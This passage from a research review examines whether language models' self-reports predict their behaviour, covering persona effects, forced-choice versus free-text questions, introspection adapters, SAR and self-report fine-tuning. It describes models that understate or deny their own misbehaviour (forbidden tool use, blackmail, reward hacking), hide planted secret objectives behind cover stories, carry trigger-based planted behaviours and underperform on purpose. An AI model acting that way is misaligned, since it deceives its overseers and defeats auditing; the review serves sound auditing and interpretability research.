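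These results don't reveal a fixed set of preferences beneath the personas. When the direction fitted to one persona mispredicted another's preferences, its errors leaned towards those of the first persona, and not especially towards the assistant's. Forced choices made under several roles may therefore reflect several sets of preferences, with no single criterion underlying them.

The evidence for a shared direction is also limited to certain models and kinds of persona. In the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, adding the direction did not control choices as it had in Gemma. Directions fitted to the Qwen assistant and to a version fine-tuned to be sadistic each failed to predict the other persona's preferences, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, the assistant's direction carried over to characters created by fine-tuning. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller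 models may compress preferences into a shared representation that larger ones keep separate.

Choices that vary by role can still be accurate. If Gemma really does choose harmful tasks as Kross, its choices correctly describe what it does under that prompt, but attributing them to the default assistant would be a mistake.

### One criterion under several roles

A researcher could separate a role's effect on reports from its effect on behaviour by training a model on one criterion, then varying both the role and the form of the question. Suppose one copy of a model learns to choose the flat on the higher floor and another learns to choose the lower one. Each copy then answers with no role instruction, as a retired mountaineer, and as someone afraid of heights. A further role, such as a merchant, could show whether an instruction matters even when it has no obvious connection with floors.

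The researcher would first have each copy choose between flats under every role. If the fear of heights makes the first copy choose lower floors, a report that it prefers lower floors is accurate for that role. A report is distorted only if it changes while the choices stay the same.

Each copy would then describe in free text how it chooses a flat. In a separate conversation, it would answer whether it prefers higher or lower floors, with the order of the two options varied. In this invented example, the roles don't change the copies' choices. The percentages show how often each copy reports preferring higher floors. The copy trained to choose higher floors is listed first.

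| Role | Free text | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% and 10% | 90% and 20% |
| Retired mountaineer | 95% and 90% | 98% and 70% |
| Afraid of heights | 5% and 2% | 40% and 5% |

As with the two lizard models, the useful measure is the difference between the copies. Log-odds keep it comparable when the percentages approach 0 or 100:

E = ln(p_high/(1 − p_high)) − ln(p_low/(1 − p_low)).

Here p_high and p_low are the shares for the copies trained on higher and lower floors. With no role, *E* is 2.6 in free text and 3.6 in forced choice. When the role is a person afraid of heights, *E* falls to 0.9 in free text but only to 2.5 in forced choice. Results like these would mean that forced choice preserves much more of the criterion's influence when the role conflicts with it.

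A few unrelated questions would help detect a change of character. If the copy trained to choose flats on higher floors has no role instruction and its answers also express a love of climbing, the training has probably affected more than its choice of flats.

No known study has tested whether forced choice recovers a learned criterion better than free text when a role contradicts it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) measures trained behaviours under role prompts such as a competitor and a merchant, but not the models' self-reports about them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* compares planted preferences with self-reports, but ties the preferences to fictitious characters, so it doesn't test one criterion under conflicting roles. Han and colleagues varied the persona and measured both questionnaire answers and behaviour, but didn't plant a criterion.

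*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* also describes an internal measurement that a researcher could add to such a test. It estimates how much each part of a model contributes to a decision and to a report about that decision. The two patterns were more similar in models that reported their decisions accurately. If the patterns became less similar when a copy started to play someone afraid of heights, the report would more likely be coming from the role than from the learned preference for higher floors.

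## Does a self-report describe this model or AI assistants in general?

A model's self-report can predict its behaviour without containing anything specific to that model. For example, a researcher might ask in which exam subjects the model most often abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The training data includes a lot of text about AI assistants, so the model can guess that they give in more on obscure subjects than on familiar ones. The guess will be accurate if the model is a typical assistant, but any other model could have made the same guess.

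When researchers plant a criterion by fine-tuning, they can ask the model the same question beforehand and use its answer as a baseline. A tendency that built up over the whole of training has no such baseline, because there is no copy of the model without it. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compare a model's report with predictions that are not based on that model.

### Taking the model out of the question

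The simplest comparison is a *generic-subject control*. The researcher asks the model how often it would give in, then how often capable AI agents in general would. If both answers predict the model's behaviour equally well, asking about the model itself has not improved the prediction.

A researcher can also ask other models about themselves and check how well their answers predict the first model, or skip the questions and average the other models' measured rates. In the remaining control, the researcher shows a model its own measured rates in some situations and asks it to predict the rest, then gives the same record to an outside analyst, which in this study was always Claude Sonnet 4.

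A model can only show self-knowledge where it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much room there is with

self-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement error would allow. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 0.56, so a little over half of the measurable variation is the model's own. The estimates ran from about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for breaking an airline's policy. They depend on which models are in the comparison.

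### Nine evaluations and twelve model entries

The study covered nine evaluations. Each one splits a behaviour into situations, such as exam subjects, and measures a rate in each.

| Evaluation | What the rate measures | Situations tested |
|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Difference in favourable decisions between demographic groups | 33 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 10 |
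| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 23 |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Picking an answer believed wrong because it earns more points | 23 |
| τ² policy | Making a booking change that an airline's rules forbid | 7 |
| τ² transfer | Handing an airline customer over to a person | 7 |
| MASK | Asserting something the model does not believe, under pressure | 9 |
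| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 24 |

Six of the twelve entries were smaller models, such as Llama-3.3-70B. The other six came from three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each run once with reasoning and once without. Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen methods of predicting the rates. They chose each method's settings on one set of situations and scored the method once on another.

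The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations, averaged over models and evaluations. The average excludes 15 of the 108 combinations because the behaviour was constant or too noisy to rank. Correlation does not depend on the overall level of the predictions, so a model that predicts 5%, 10% and 15% when the true rates are 55%, 60% and 65% scores 1. The researchers therefore measured bias separately.

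The first column below shows results when the model received only a description of each situation, and the second shows results when it saw the exact test items.

| Method | Description only | Exact items |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the model itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| Choice between two situations | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Question about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.10 | +0.35 |

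The average of other models' measured rates, which involves no questions at all, scored +0.53.

### When does forced choice help?

In the paired comparison, the model read two situations and chose the one in which it was more likely to take the action. Some versions also let it call the two equal. When the model had only a description to go on, this worked much better than asking it for a rate. The paired comparison's score of +0.22 leaves out DiscrimEval, where the method did not apply. This hardly affects the result, since without DiscrimEval the direct question would score about +0.05 and the generic one would stay at +0.16.

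Much of the gain came where models flatly denied the behaviour when asked directly. On PropensityBench, every model put its own rate at practically zero in every situation, which scores 0, whereas the paired comparison scored +0.21.

Like the paired comparison, the generic question does not require the model to report its own rate, and it scored +0.26 on PropensityBench. Forced choice may therefore have recovered knowledge of AI assistants in general. A generic version of the paired comparison would test this by asking which of two situations would make a capable AI agent more likely to act. Blandfort and Pawar write that every method of asking has a matched generic control, but neither their main results nor their appendices report one for the paired comparison. Without that control, the +0.22 is evidence that forced choice improves prediction, but not that it improves access to a learned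 criterion.

The same gap makes it hard to explain why the frontier models' paired-comparison scores averaged 0.42 with reasoning and 0.13 without. Reasoning may have helped the models draw on information about their own tendencies, or it may only have helped them work out which situation would tempt any assistant.

Once the models were shown the exact items, forced choice lost its average advantage over the direct question, but results varied by behaviour. Forced choice did better on PropensityBench (+0.32 against +0.06) and MASK (+0.47 against +0.20), where an honest answer is embarrassing. It did far worse on exam accuracy (+0.09 against +0.43). Researchers would therefore do better to reserve it for behaviour that models tend to deny.

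### Admitting to a behaviour without naming it

If models deny misbehaviour because admitting it looks bad, a format that hides the admission should get more honest answers. Survey researchers use the *list experiment* to do this. One group of respondents sees a list of harmless behaviours and reports only how many apply to them, not which ones. Another group does the same with a sensitive behaviour added to the list. If the average count rises from 2.0 to 2.3, about 30% of respondents engage in the sensitive behaviour.

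Blandfort and Pawar adapted this to models, using lists of four or six behaviours and 100 runs per situation. They tried it on the six smaller models and four evaluations, using only the situations set aside for development. The correlation with measured rates was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to +0.10). Because the method also used about half of all their prediction calls, they didn't extend it to the frontier models.

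The null result is evidence against one kind of withholding, in which a model has an accurate answer and gives it once the answer is deniable. It is weaker evidence against other kinds. A list experiment works on people because they understand that reporting only a count protects them. A model that has learned to describe itself as well behaved would leave the sensitive item out of its count for the same reason that it answers 0% to a direct question.

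Other disguises worked on at most one model each. A prompt that used slang and remarked that models do this all the time got Llama 4 Maverick to stop denying the behaviour on PropensityBench and produced a correlation of about 0.47, but it did not work on the other models. Describing the test more fully sometimes made the self-reports worse. Gemini's average prediction for its own reward hacking fell from 75% to zero when the prompt stated that the behaviour meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

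### Whose behaviour do the answers fit?

The +0.35 for other models' answers looks like proof that other models know a model better than it knows itself. Averaging alone could produce that figure. If *k* sets of answers each correlate with behaviour at *r* and with one another at ρ, their average correlates with behaviour at

r × √(k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

With ten models, an *r* of 0.25 and an invented ρ of 0.5, the average scores 0.34, although no single model scores above 0.25.

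Comparing single models avoids this problem. Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against its own behaviour and against every other model's. With the exact items shown, the answers scored +0.27 against the model's own behaviour and +0.25 against other models' behaviour. If models were reporting something specific to themselves, the first figure should be clearly higher.

This test also addresses a weakness of the generic-subject control. A model might answer a question about AI agents in general by describing itself, so the two questions would score the same even if its self-knowledge were excellent. In that case, both sets of answers should fit the model's own behaviour best, but that advantage was tiny for both.

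The records of past behaviour gave a similar result. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the remaining rates from the models' records better (+0.28) than the models themselves did (+0.19). It may just be better at reading records, so the researchers had the six smaller models read one another's records. They scored +0.24 on their own records and +0.25 on the others'.

These results don't rule out some self-knowledge. With the items shown, asking about the model itself gave a correlation 0.20 higher than the generic question on both airline evaluations, where models differ a great deal. But each correlation was calculated from only seven situations per model, too few to distinguish this difference from noise. Self-prediction also slightly improved on predictions from the other models' behaviour, mainly for sycophancy and DiscrimEval, although a good guess about the items could produce the same improvement.

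### The first-person bias

Asking a model about "you" instead of AI agents in general changes the rates it gives more than it changes their accuracy. On the six evaluations where a high rate is clearly bad, models rated themselves 15 percentage points lower on average than AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they were shown the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher when working from a description. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

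Models' lower estimates for themselves are sometimes more accurate than their estimates for AI agents in general. For reward hacking, models understated their own rates by only 2 points on average, while their answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Over all nine evaluations, asking about AI agents in general reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but the typical error of individual predictions was slightly larger (27 points against 25).

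Part of the bias may come from how models interpret the question. Blandfort and Pawar varied the wording for the six smaller models. The models answered exactly 0 in 72% of cases when asked what "you" would do, but in 49% when only the subject of the question changed to AI agents. Some replies to the "you" question stated a policy that the model would not do such a thing, while replies to the generic question estimated how often it happens. The generic answers became less accurate when Blandfort and Pawar also rewrote the situation in the third person. Their correlation fell from 0.19 to 0.06, no better than that of the answers about "you".

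### Training on the model's own record

If models lack this knowledge, a developer could try to supply it by fine-tuning them on their measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models and found that the training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to report. They measured how much more often a model admits to a behaviour when the admission is a "yes" than when it is a "no".

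After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its gaps from before training (0.95) than with its new ones (0.85), so it was partly describing its old behaviour. Gemma-4-31B changed much less, and its predictions fitted its old and new gaps about equally well. Blandfort and Pawar say the retrained Llama also partly reported its old behaviour, though in their figures its predictions correlated more strongly with its new gaps.

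A developer therefore has to measure the behaviour again after training. Even then, self-reports can score better because training has made the model's behaviour more typical, as happened with Llama. Its reports on DiscrimEval improved by 0.22, but the average of other models' behaviour, which involves no report from Llama, also predicted Llama's behaviour better, by 0.13.

### The case for privileged access

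A model has *privileged access* to a fact about itself if it can report the fact better than another model with the same evidence. The best-known argument that models have such access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about the replies they would give to single hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might have to give the second character of its reply, or say whether the reply would be an even number. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

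The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 such questions about its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's behaviour. On kinds of prompt that neither model had trained on, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%), so Llama's advantage can't be due to its being the stronger model. More training examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

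*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation. Two models with different training data or built-in biases may find each other hard to imitate, so each would predict itself better than the other could, even without introspection. A second experiment by Binder and colleagues partly addresses this objection. They changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but didn't train it on any new questions about itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

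Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. If a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why the method failed for properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review, since a long reply doesn't fit into a single forward pass.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that such simulation involves privileged access but denies that it amounts to monitoring one's own states, since the model only runs its ordinary computation and reports the result. The paper also shows how easily other experiments can seem to demonstrate privileged access. In one, a prompt contradicted a fact that Llama 3 70B had learned, and the model had to rate the strength of its stored belief on a three-level scale. It was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier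 that saw only two of the names involved was right 50% of the time.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) provides more recent support, using models with no self-prediction training. Among other tasks, models had to predict a particular word of their next reply and identify which of five similar questions had produced a given reply. Models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). The comparison is weaker than Binder's in one respect, because the other models had no training on the behaviour they were predicting. However, the prompts drew very different answers from different models, so knowledge specific to one model could improve predictions.

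### Self-descriptions compared across 25 models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares models with one another instead of comparing situations within a model. This design removes the generic answer, because if every model gave the same description of a typical assistant, the descriptions could not predict which models are wordier or more cautious.

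A poor match on a human personality test might only mean that human traits don't fit models, so Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five traits, and each model's profile was very stable. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. A panel of language models rated them all, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

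| Trait | Self-report and people's ratings | People's and language models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and language models agreed fairly well about which models were guarded, but the models' self-descriptions did not match those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average. The self-descriptions differed consistently from model to model, so they were not simply generic, but for most traits the differences had little to do with behaviour.

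Noise in the human ratings limited the possible correlation to between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. The correlation of 0.40 for verbosity is fairly strong given that limit, but with only 25 models its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The question format also mattered. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through scenarios with four possible answers, the ranking of the models was unrelated to the earlier one.

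Self-reported responsiveness matched the language models' ratings (0.53) much better than people's (0.18). A researcher who used only language models as judges would have concluded that this self-report was valid. Self-reports and automated ratings may reflect the same idea of what a responsive assistant is like, but Contreras had too few models to rule out chance.

### Which results really conflict?

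Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies asked about different kinds of fact. Binder and colleagues asked about one reply to one prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates over many situations. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training to test whether learning to report single replies also improves reports of rates. Llama's accuracy on single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its reported rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

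The two studies agree where they tested the same behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer under pushback, and its predictions were right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same behaviour, predicted Llama slightly better, at 76.5%.

The models Plunkett and colleagues studied reported random attribute weights, which they couldn't have inferred from general knowledge about assistants. Ordinary self-reports could still be generic, because a model might report an arbitrary planted criterion but give a stock description when asked about sycophancy.

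Studies still disagree about whether models with no special training show a self-advantage on single prompts. Naphade and colleagues found one, but Binder's models, before training, did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Blandfort and Pawar's models also predicted their outcomes one item at a time, and their answers fitted other models almost as well as they fitted the models that gave them. The choice of prompts could explain the difference, since Naphade and colleagues selected tasks on which models behave differently. To measure how much of the advantage depends on a model predicting itself, researchers could reword Naphade and colleagues' questions to ask about AI models in general, then score the answers against each model's behaviour.

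## What other constraints on the answer help, and can reporting be trained?

A list of options helps only if someone has already thought of the right description. Asking for a single word or giving the start of a sentence also limits the answer, but the model has to come up with the content.

### Asking about an invented word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried both kinds of question on criteria attached to invented words. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers added a new word to Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's embedding. Each training prompt ended by asking for "a [new word] answer", and the training answers all shared a property, such as being one sentence long. After training, the model's answers to new questions also had that property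 when the prompt included the word. The word therefore acts as a trigger, and any question about its meaning has to contain it.

For one-word answers, the researchers asked for five synonyms and started the reply themselves with "Ok, here's a list of 5 synonyms for". For longer answers, they used twelve questions with openings such as "responses are characterized by". A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the longer answers into one instruction.

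To test a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the invented word, which they call *plug-in evaluation*. The score is

(x − base)/(target − base),

where *x* is the average of the measured property with the description in the prompt, *base* is its average in ordinary replies and *target* is its average in the training answers. Ordinary replies had 42.9 sentences on average and the one-sentence training answers had 1.2, so a description that cut the average to 22 would score 50%.

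| Property of the answers | Invented word | Condensed description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |

The last column is optimistic because it shows the synonym that turned out to work best. The first synonym on each list averaged only 25%.

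A description can also change a model's behaviour even if a person would learn nothing from reading it. In an informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4.

Some synonyms may come from the word an embedding started as, rather than from the training. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of the one for "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Asking for a "precise" answer shortens replies, with a score of 48%, but this doesn't show that the model was describing the word's learned meaning. The word for long answers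 also started from "accurate", yet its synonyms included "lengthy" and "extensive", which must reflect the training. Asking for synonyms of each word before training it would show which ones come from its starting point.

The condensed descriptions have a similar weakness. The one for wrong answers included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters. The score doesn't distinguish such replies from fluent falsehoods, which are also wrong. For "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected the word's frequent use in Gemma's answers and that Gemma never described the habit.

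### Supplying the start of the answer

A fixed opening makes the assistant's stock description less likely because that description no longer fits the sentence. Kutsyk and Zieliński use openings such as "One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". The effect follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(description | opening) = P(opening followed by description)/P(opening).

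Suppose that a model not given this opening uses it 1% of the time and gives the stock reply the other 99%. Suppose also that a fifth of the replies with the opening describe the true criterion and the rest describe something invented. Supplying the opening raises the share of true descriptions from 0.2% to 20% and the share of inventions from 0.8% to 80%, so there are still four inventions for every true description. The opening gets the model to describe a criterion instead of giving the stock reply, but it doesn't make the model any better at choosing the true one.

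The opening also presupposes that the model has something unusual to report, even when it begins with "No". For example, when a model is asked whether its habits are certain to match a typical chatbot's, one prepared answer begins "No. If anything, the thing to watch is that I can". A model with no unusual habits cannot finish that sentence honestly. A researcher therefore needs to give the same opening to the model as it was before fine-tuning and see what it writes.

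A model can also give a cover story when researchers begin its answer for it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a secret objective in its system prompt, with orders to hide it, and later began its answers with "My secret objective is". The model revealed every detail in all four tasks. The researchers then added a harmless objective to the system prompt for the model to mention if questioned. The amount of true detail fell by 40–48% in three of the tasks, and the harmless objective appeared in 97–100% of the interrogations.

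### Training one reporter for many models

Training on correctly stated weights improved the reports of the models that Plunkett and colleagues studied. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, apply the same idea to descriptions in free text. An *introspection adapter* is a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning taught it. They train it as follows:

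1. They fine-tune hundreds of copies of one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, each with a different planted behaviour. One copy mentions tidal pools in any context, and another introduces errors when asked to fix spelling.
2. They write a first-person description of each behaviour.
3. They attach the same adapter to one copy after another, ask general questions about unusual behaviour, and train the adapter so that each copy gives its own description. The copies themselves don't change.
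4. They collect reports from copies they had set aside, have a language model score them for accuracy, and train the adapter to favour the accurate ones.

The finished adapter can then be attached to any new model fine-tuned from the same base.

A single adapter has to draw a different description from each copy, so it can't succeed by storing one answer. The information that distinguishes the tidal-pool copy from the spelling copy has to come from each copy's own weights. Very small adapters also work to some extent. A single steering vector at one layer of Qwen3-14B multiplied the model's rate of correct reports by about 2.4. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the training mostly elicits an ability the models already have, though they do not claim that the reports meet Binder's standard for introspection.

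An adapter can still store the kinds of behaviour it saw in training and guess among them. On new behaviours of familiar kinds, the rate of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter it stayed below 10%. Four harder tests used Llama models made by quite different methods:

| Models tested | Measure | With the adapter | Comparison |
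|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench: 56 models trained to hide one of 14 behaviours | An auditing program's ten guesses include the right behaviour | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| Nine models that comply with encrypted harmful requests | Five guesses drawn from the reports include the right behaviour | 58% | None |
| One model that exploits flaws in the system that scores its answers | Behaviours admitted, out of 52 | 16 | 2 without the adapter |
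| Two models that deliberately underperform | Share of replies that claim deliberate underperformance | 33% | 16% on AuditBench models |

The first two results come from tests that allowed several guesses, and the auditing program could also chat with the model, so neither result measures how accurate a single report is. On AuditBench, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description when fitted with the adapter.

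The last row shows how a report can depend on the model being tested but get its content from elsewhere. The typical reply was that the model would answer some category of question incorrectly unless the prompt included a password. The adapter had learned this pattern from password-locked models in its training set, and the two tested models didn't behave this way. Something about the two models doubled the rate of such claims, but Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that it could have been an unrelated feature, such as how the models were trained. The researchers had no harmless Llama model as a control.

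They also report a high rate of false positives. On the base model, which had no planted behaviour, many reports described behaviours from the adapter's training set. Adding copies that play harmless roles to that set reduced how often the adapter brought out harmful traits on some AuditBench models, from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it had learned to expect harmless ones.

Recognising a behaviour may be easier to train than describing it. When Shenoy and colleagues also trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions, it was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a given behaviour. An auditor could use free text to find candidate behaviours and then ask about each one, along with some behaviours the model is known not to have.

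### Training a reporter for each model

Kutsyk and Zieliński train a new adapter, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), for each model they examine, using that model's fine-tuning data. They reason that a learned behaviour corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state, and that this direction has little influence when someone asks the model about itself.

They estimate the *behaviour direction* by running the model on up to 500 of its training prompts and an equal number of ordinary prompts. They record the model's internal state just before each reply begins, then subtract the average for the ordinary prompts from the average for the training prompts. They also find a second direction, which separates describing a behaviour from performing it, by comparing pairs of answers with the same content, such as one that mentions Spanish culture in English and one written in Spanish.

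They then train the adapter on 37 general questions with unfinished answers, like the one quoted earlier. None of them mentions a specific behaviour. The quantity to be minimised is

L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S.

- L_CE is the usual next-word penalty, applied to the unfinished answers. It keeps the model replying in English and in the manner of those openings.
- L_A is the average of max(0, η − cos(h, v)) over eight layers. Here *h* is the internal state, *v* is the behaviour direction, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With η = 0.2, a cosine of 0.05 costs 0.15, and a cosine of 0.2 or more costs nothing. This term keeps the behaviour active while the model describes itself.
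- L_S is the average of max(0, τ − cos(h, s)), where *s* is the direction of describing as opposed to performing, and τ is a minimum set for each layer. This term stops the model from slipping into the behaviour.

The weights λ_A and λ_S are 1 and 10. Kutsyk and Zieliński removed one term at a time for a model that switches to French after a trigger:

| Training | Questions with a correct report in English | Replies in French, out of 500 |
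|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 53% | 7 |
| Without L_CE | 0% | 498 |
| Without L_A | 16% | 1 |
| Without L_S | 19% | 0 |
| All terms, but a random direction for *v* | 0% | 0 |

The last row is a control that used random directions with the same lengths as the real ones and the same angles between layers. The reports therefore depend on the particular direction, not on just any disturbance of the model.

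### Eight fine-tuned models compared

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with a published introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a planted behaviour and one without. They asked the same 100 general questions as in their tests without an adapter and supplied no opening. They again counted a question as a success if at least one of five replies described the behaviour. On average, SAR succeeded on 66% of questions and the introspection adapter on 39%.

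A language model judged the replies, and it was generous. Four people and two other language models checked a sample, and Kutsyk and Zieliński used their verdicts to correct the share of individual replies that described the behaviour:

| Planted behaviour | SAR | Introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to French after a trigger | 57% | 4% |
| Inserts French phrases when the prompt contains some French | 30% | 100% |
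| Phrases replies as requests for cooperation | 9% | 0% |
| Answers in the style of a computer terminal | 17% | 75% |
| Adds poison to fish recipes, and gives other harmful advice | 77% | 10% |
| Names former German cities, and brings up German nationalism | 40% | 15% |
| Answers trivia questions falsely, and makes other false claims | 73% | 16% |

Each corrected figure rests on only about seven replies per verdict, so small differences mean little.

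When the introspection adapter fails, it usually produces a confident false report. For the French-switching and cooperation models, at least 99% of its replies named a distinctive behaviour that the model didn't have. Across all eight models, the original judge classed 59% of the adapter's replies and 29% of SAR's as inventions. The raters' corrections left the adapter's figure unchanged and raised SAR's to 35%. Both methods also often named the right behaviour but invented a trigger for it, such as a greeting in Spanish, and the scoring didn't count this as an error.

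The model without a planted behaviour was trained on ordinary answers written by people. Because it had nothing hidden to report, a reply counted as correct if it claimed unusual thoroughness. The model made this claim on 55% of questions with no adapter, 72% with SAR and 36% with the introspection adapter. Most of the other replies with the introspection adapter were invented quirks. The model already tended to describe itself as thorough without an adapter, so SAR's 72% is not evidence that it found anything. An auditor would learn more from such a control by measuring how often the replies name a specific oddity.

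Counting a question as a success if one of five replies is correct is also generous, because an auditor doesn't know which reply is correct. For SAR on the cooperation model, 9% of replies are right. If replies are independent, at least one of five will be right about 38% of the time, but at least three of five will be right only about 0.6% of the time.

The comparison covers only one fairly small base model. Shenoy and colleagues got their main results with a model five times as large and found that introspection adapters improve with size. However, the introspection adapter's two best results may partly reflect memorisation. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed how its data was probably split and found both behaviours in the training set, though they could not confirm this. Its success also depended on how the behaviour had been planted. When they used a larger adapter in fewer layers to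 plant the habit of inserting French phrases, the introspection adapter succeeded on 10% of questions instead of 100%, while SAR stayed between 61% and 81%.

SAR also worked on Gemma 4, for which no introspection adapter was available. It raised success from 17% to 51% for switching to French, from 0% to 40% for cooperation, from 0% to 67% for terminal style and from 39% to 89% for false answers.

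### Does SAR only repeat the training data?

SAR uses the fine-tuning data, so it might report what the data contain even if the model hasn't learned it. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński took five snapshots of the French-switching model during its fine-tuning and trained a SAR adapter for each. They scored how French each snapshot's replies were, from 0 to 1, and subtracted the score without the trigger from the score with it. SAR succeeded on at most 8% of questions when this difference was 0.26 or less, and on more than half when it was 0.70 or more. All the adapters were trained on the same data, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

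Another control would be to attach the finished SAR adapter to the original Qwen model. The adapter might contain information about the model it was tested on, because its training used that model's behaviour direction, whereas an introspection adapter can't contain information about a model its developers had never seen. If the original model also claimed to switch to French with the SAR adapter attached, the answer would be coming from the adapter.

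Kutsyk and Zieliński also argue that some reports go beyond the training data. The model trained on false trivia answers said that it tends to say untrue things, and it does say untrue things outside trivia. The language-model judge found 420 such general reports among SAR's 500 replies for this model and none for the introspection adapter, though the raters' verdicts would reduce the 420 to roughly 110–150. Someone who read only the false trivia answers might guess the same generalisation, so a useful baseline would be the guesses of an outside model that sees only the training data. Blandfort and Pawar made a similar comparison by giving models' behavioural records to an outside analyst.

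### Reviewing an answer

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapter that stays off while the model writes its normal answer. A special marker then switches it on, and the model writes a review of the answer that ends with "pass" or "fail". According to Kutsyk and Zieliński, this method detected 96% of cases in an auditing game from Anthropic using Llama 3.3 70B.

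They also tried it on their French-switching model, using published training examples unrelated to French. The judge found a match for 44 of the 100 questions, but none of the matching texts mentioned France or French. A typical review described the model as behaving differently for different kinds of question and hiding this. One could plausibly write that about any model with a trigger, but the judge accepted it as a description of this one. Requiring the word "French" or "France" lowered SAR's score only from 90 to 85. Kutsyk and Zieliński treat this comparison as preliminary, partly because long reviews and one-sentence reports are hard to score on equal terms.

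### Training a model to admit mistakes

Li and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations rather than on descriptions of behaviour. In each conversation, the assistant answers a factual question and then says truthfully whether its answer was right. Half of the answers are right. They call this *self-report fine-tuning*. They then gave the model an objective in its system prompt, such as sending a student a suspicious link during a tutoring session, and told it to keep the objective confidential.

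After the task, they asked it to choose between saying that it had hidden goals and saying that it did not. They scored the answers with

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where *P* is the share of admissions that were true and *R* is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted. The score rose from 0 before the training to 0.98 after it. When the model had no hidden objective, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time.

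To find out what the objective was, Li and colleagues started with a forced choice, followed it with "Complete this sentence: My secret objective is", and then asked for further details. They counted a detail only if it came up in at least half of ten interrogations, a much stricter rule than one success in five. The trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained model revealed none. Skipping the forced choice and asking openly for the secret objective led to more denials. Li and colleagues suggest that an honest first answer makes it easier for the model to continue honestly.

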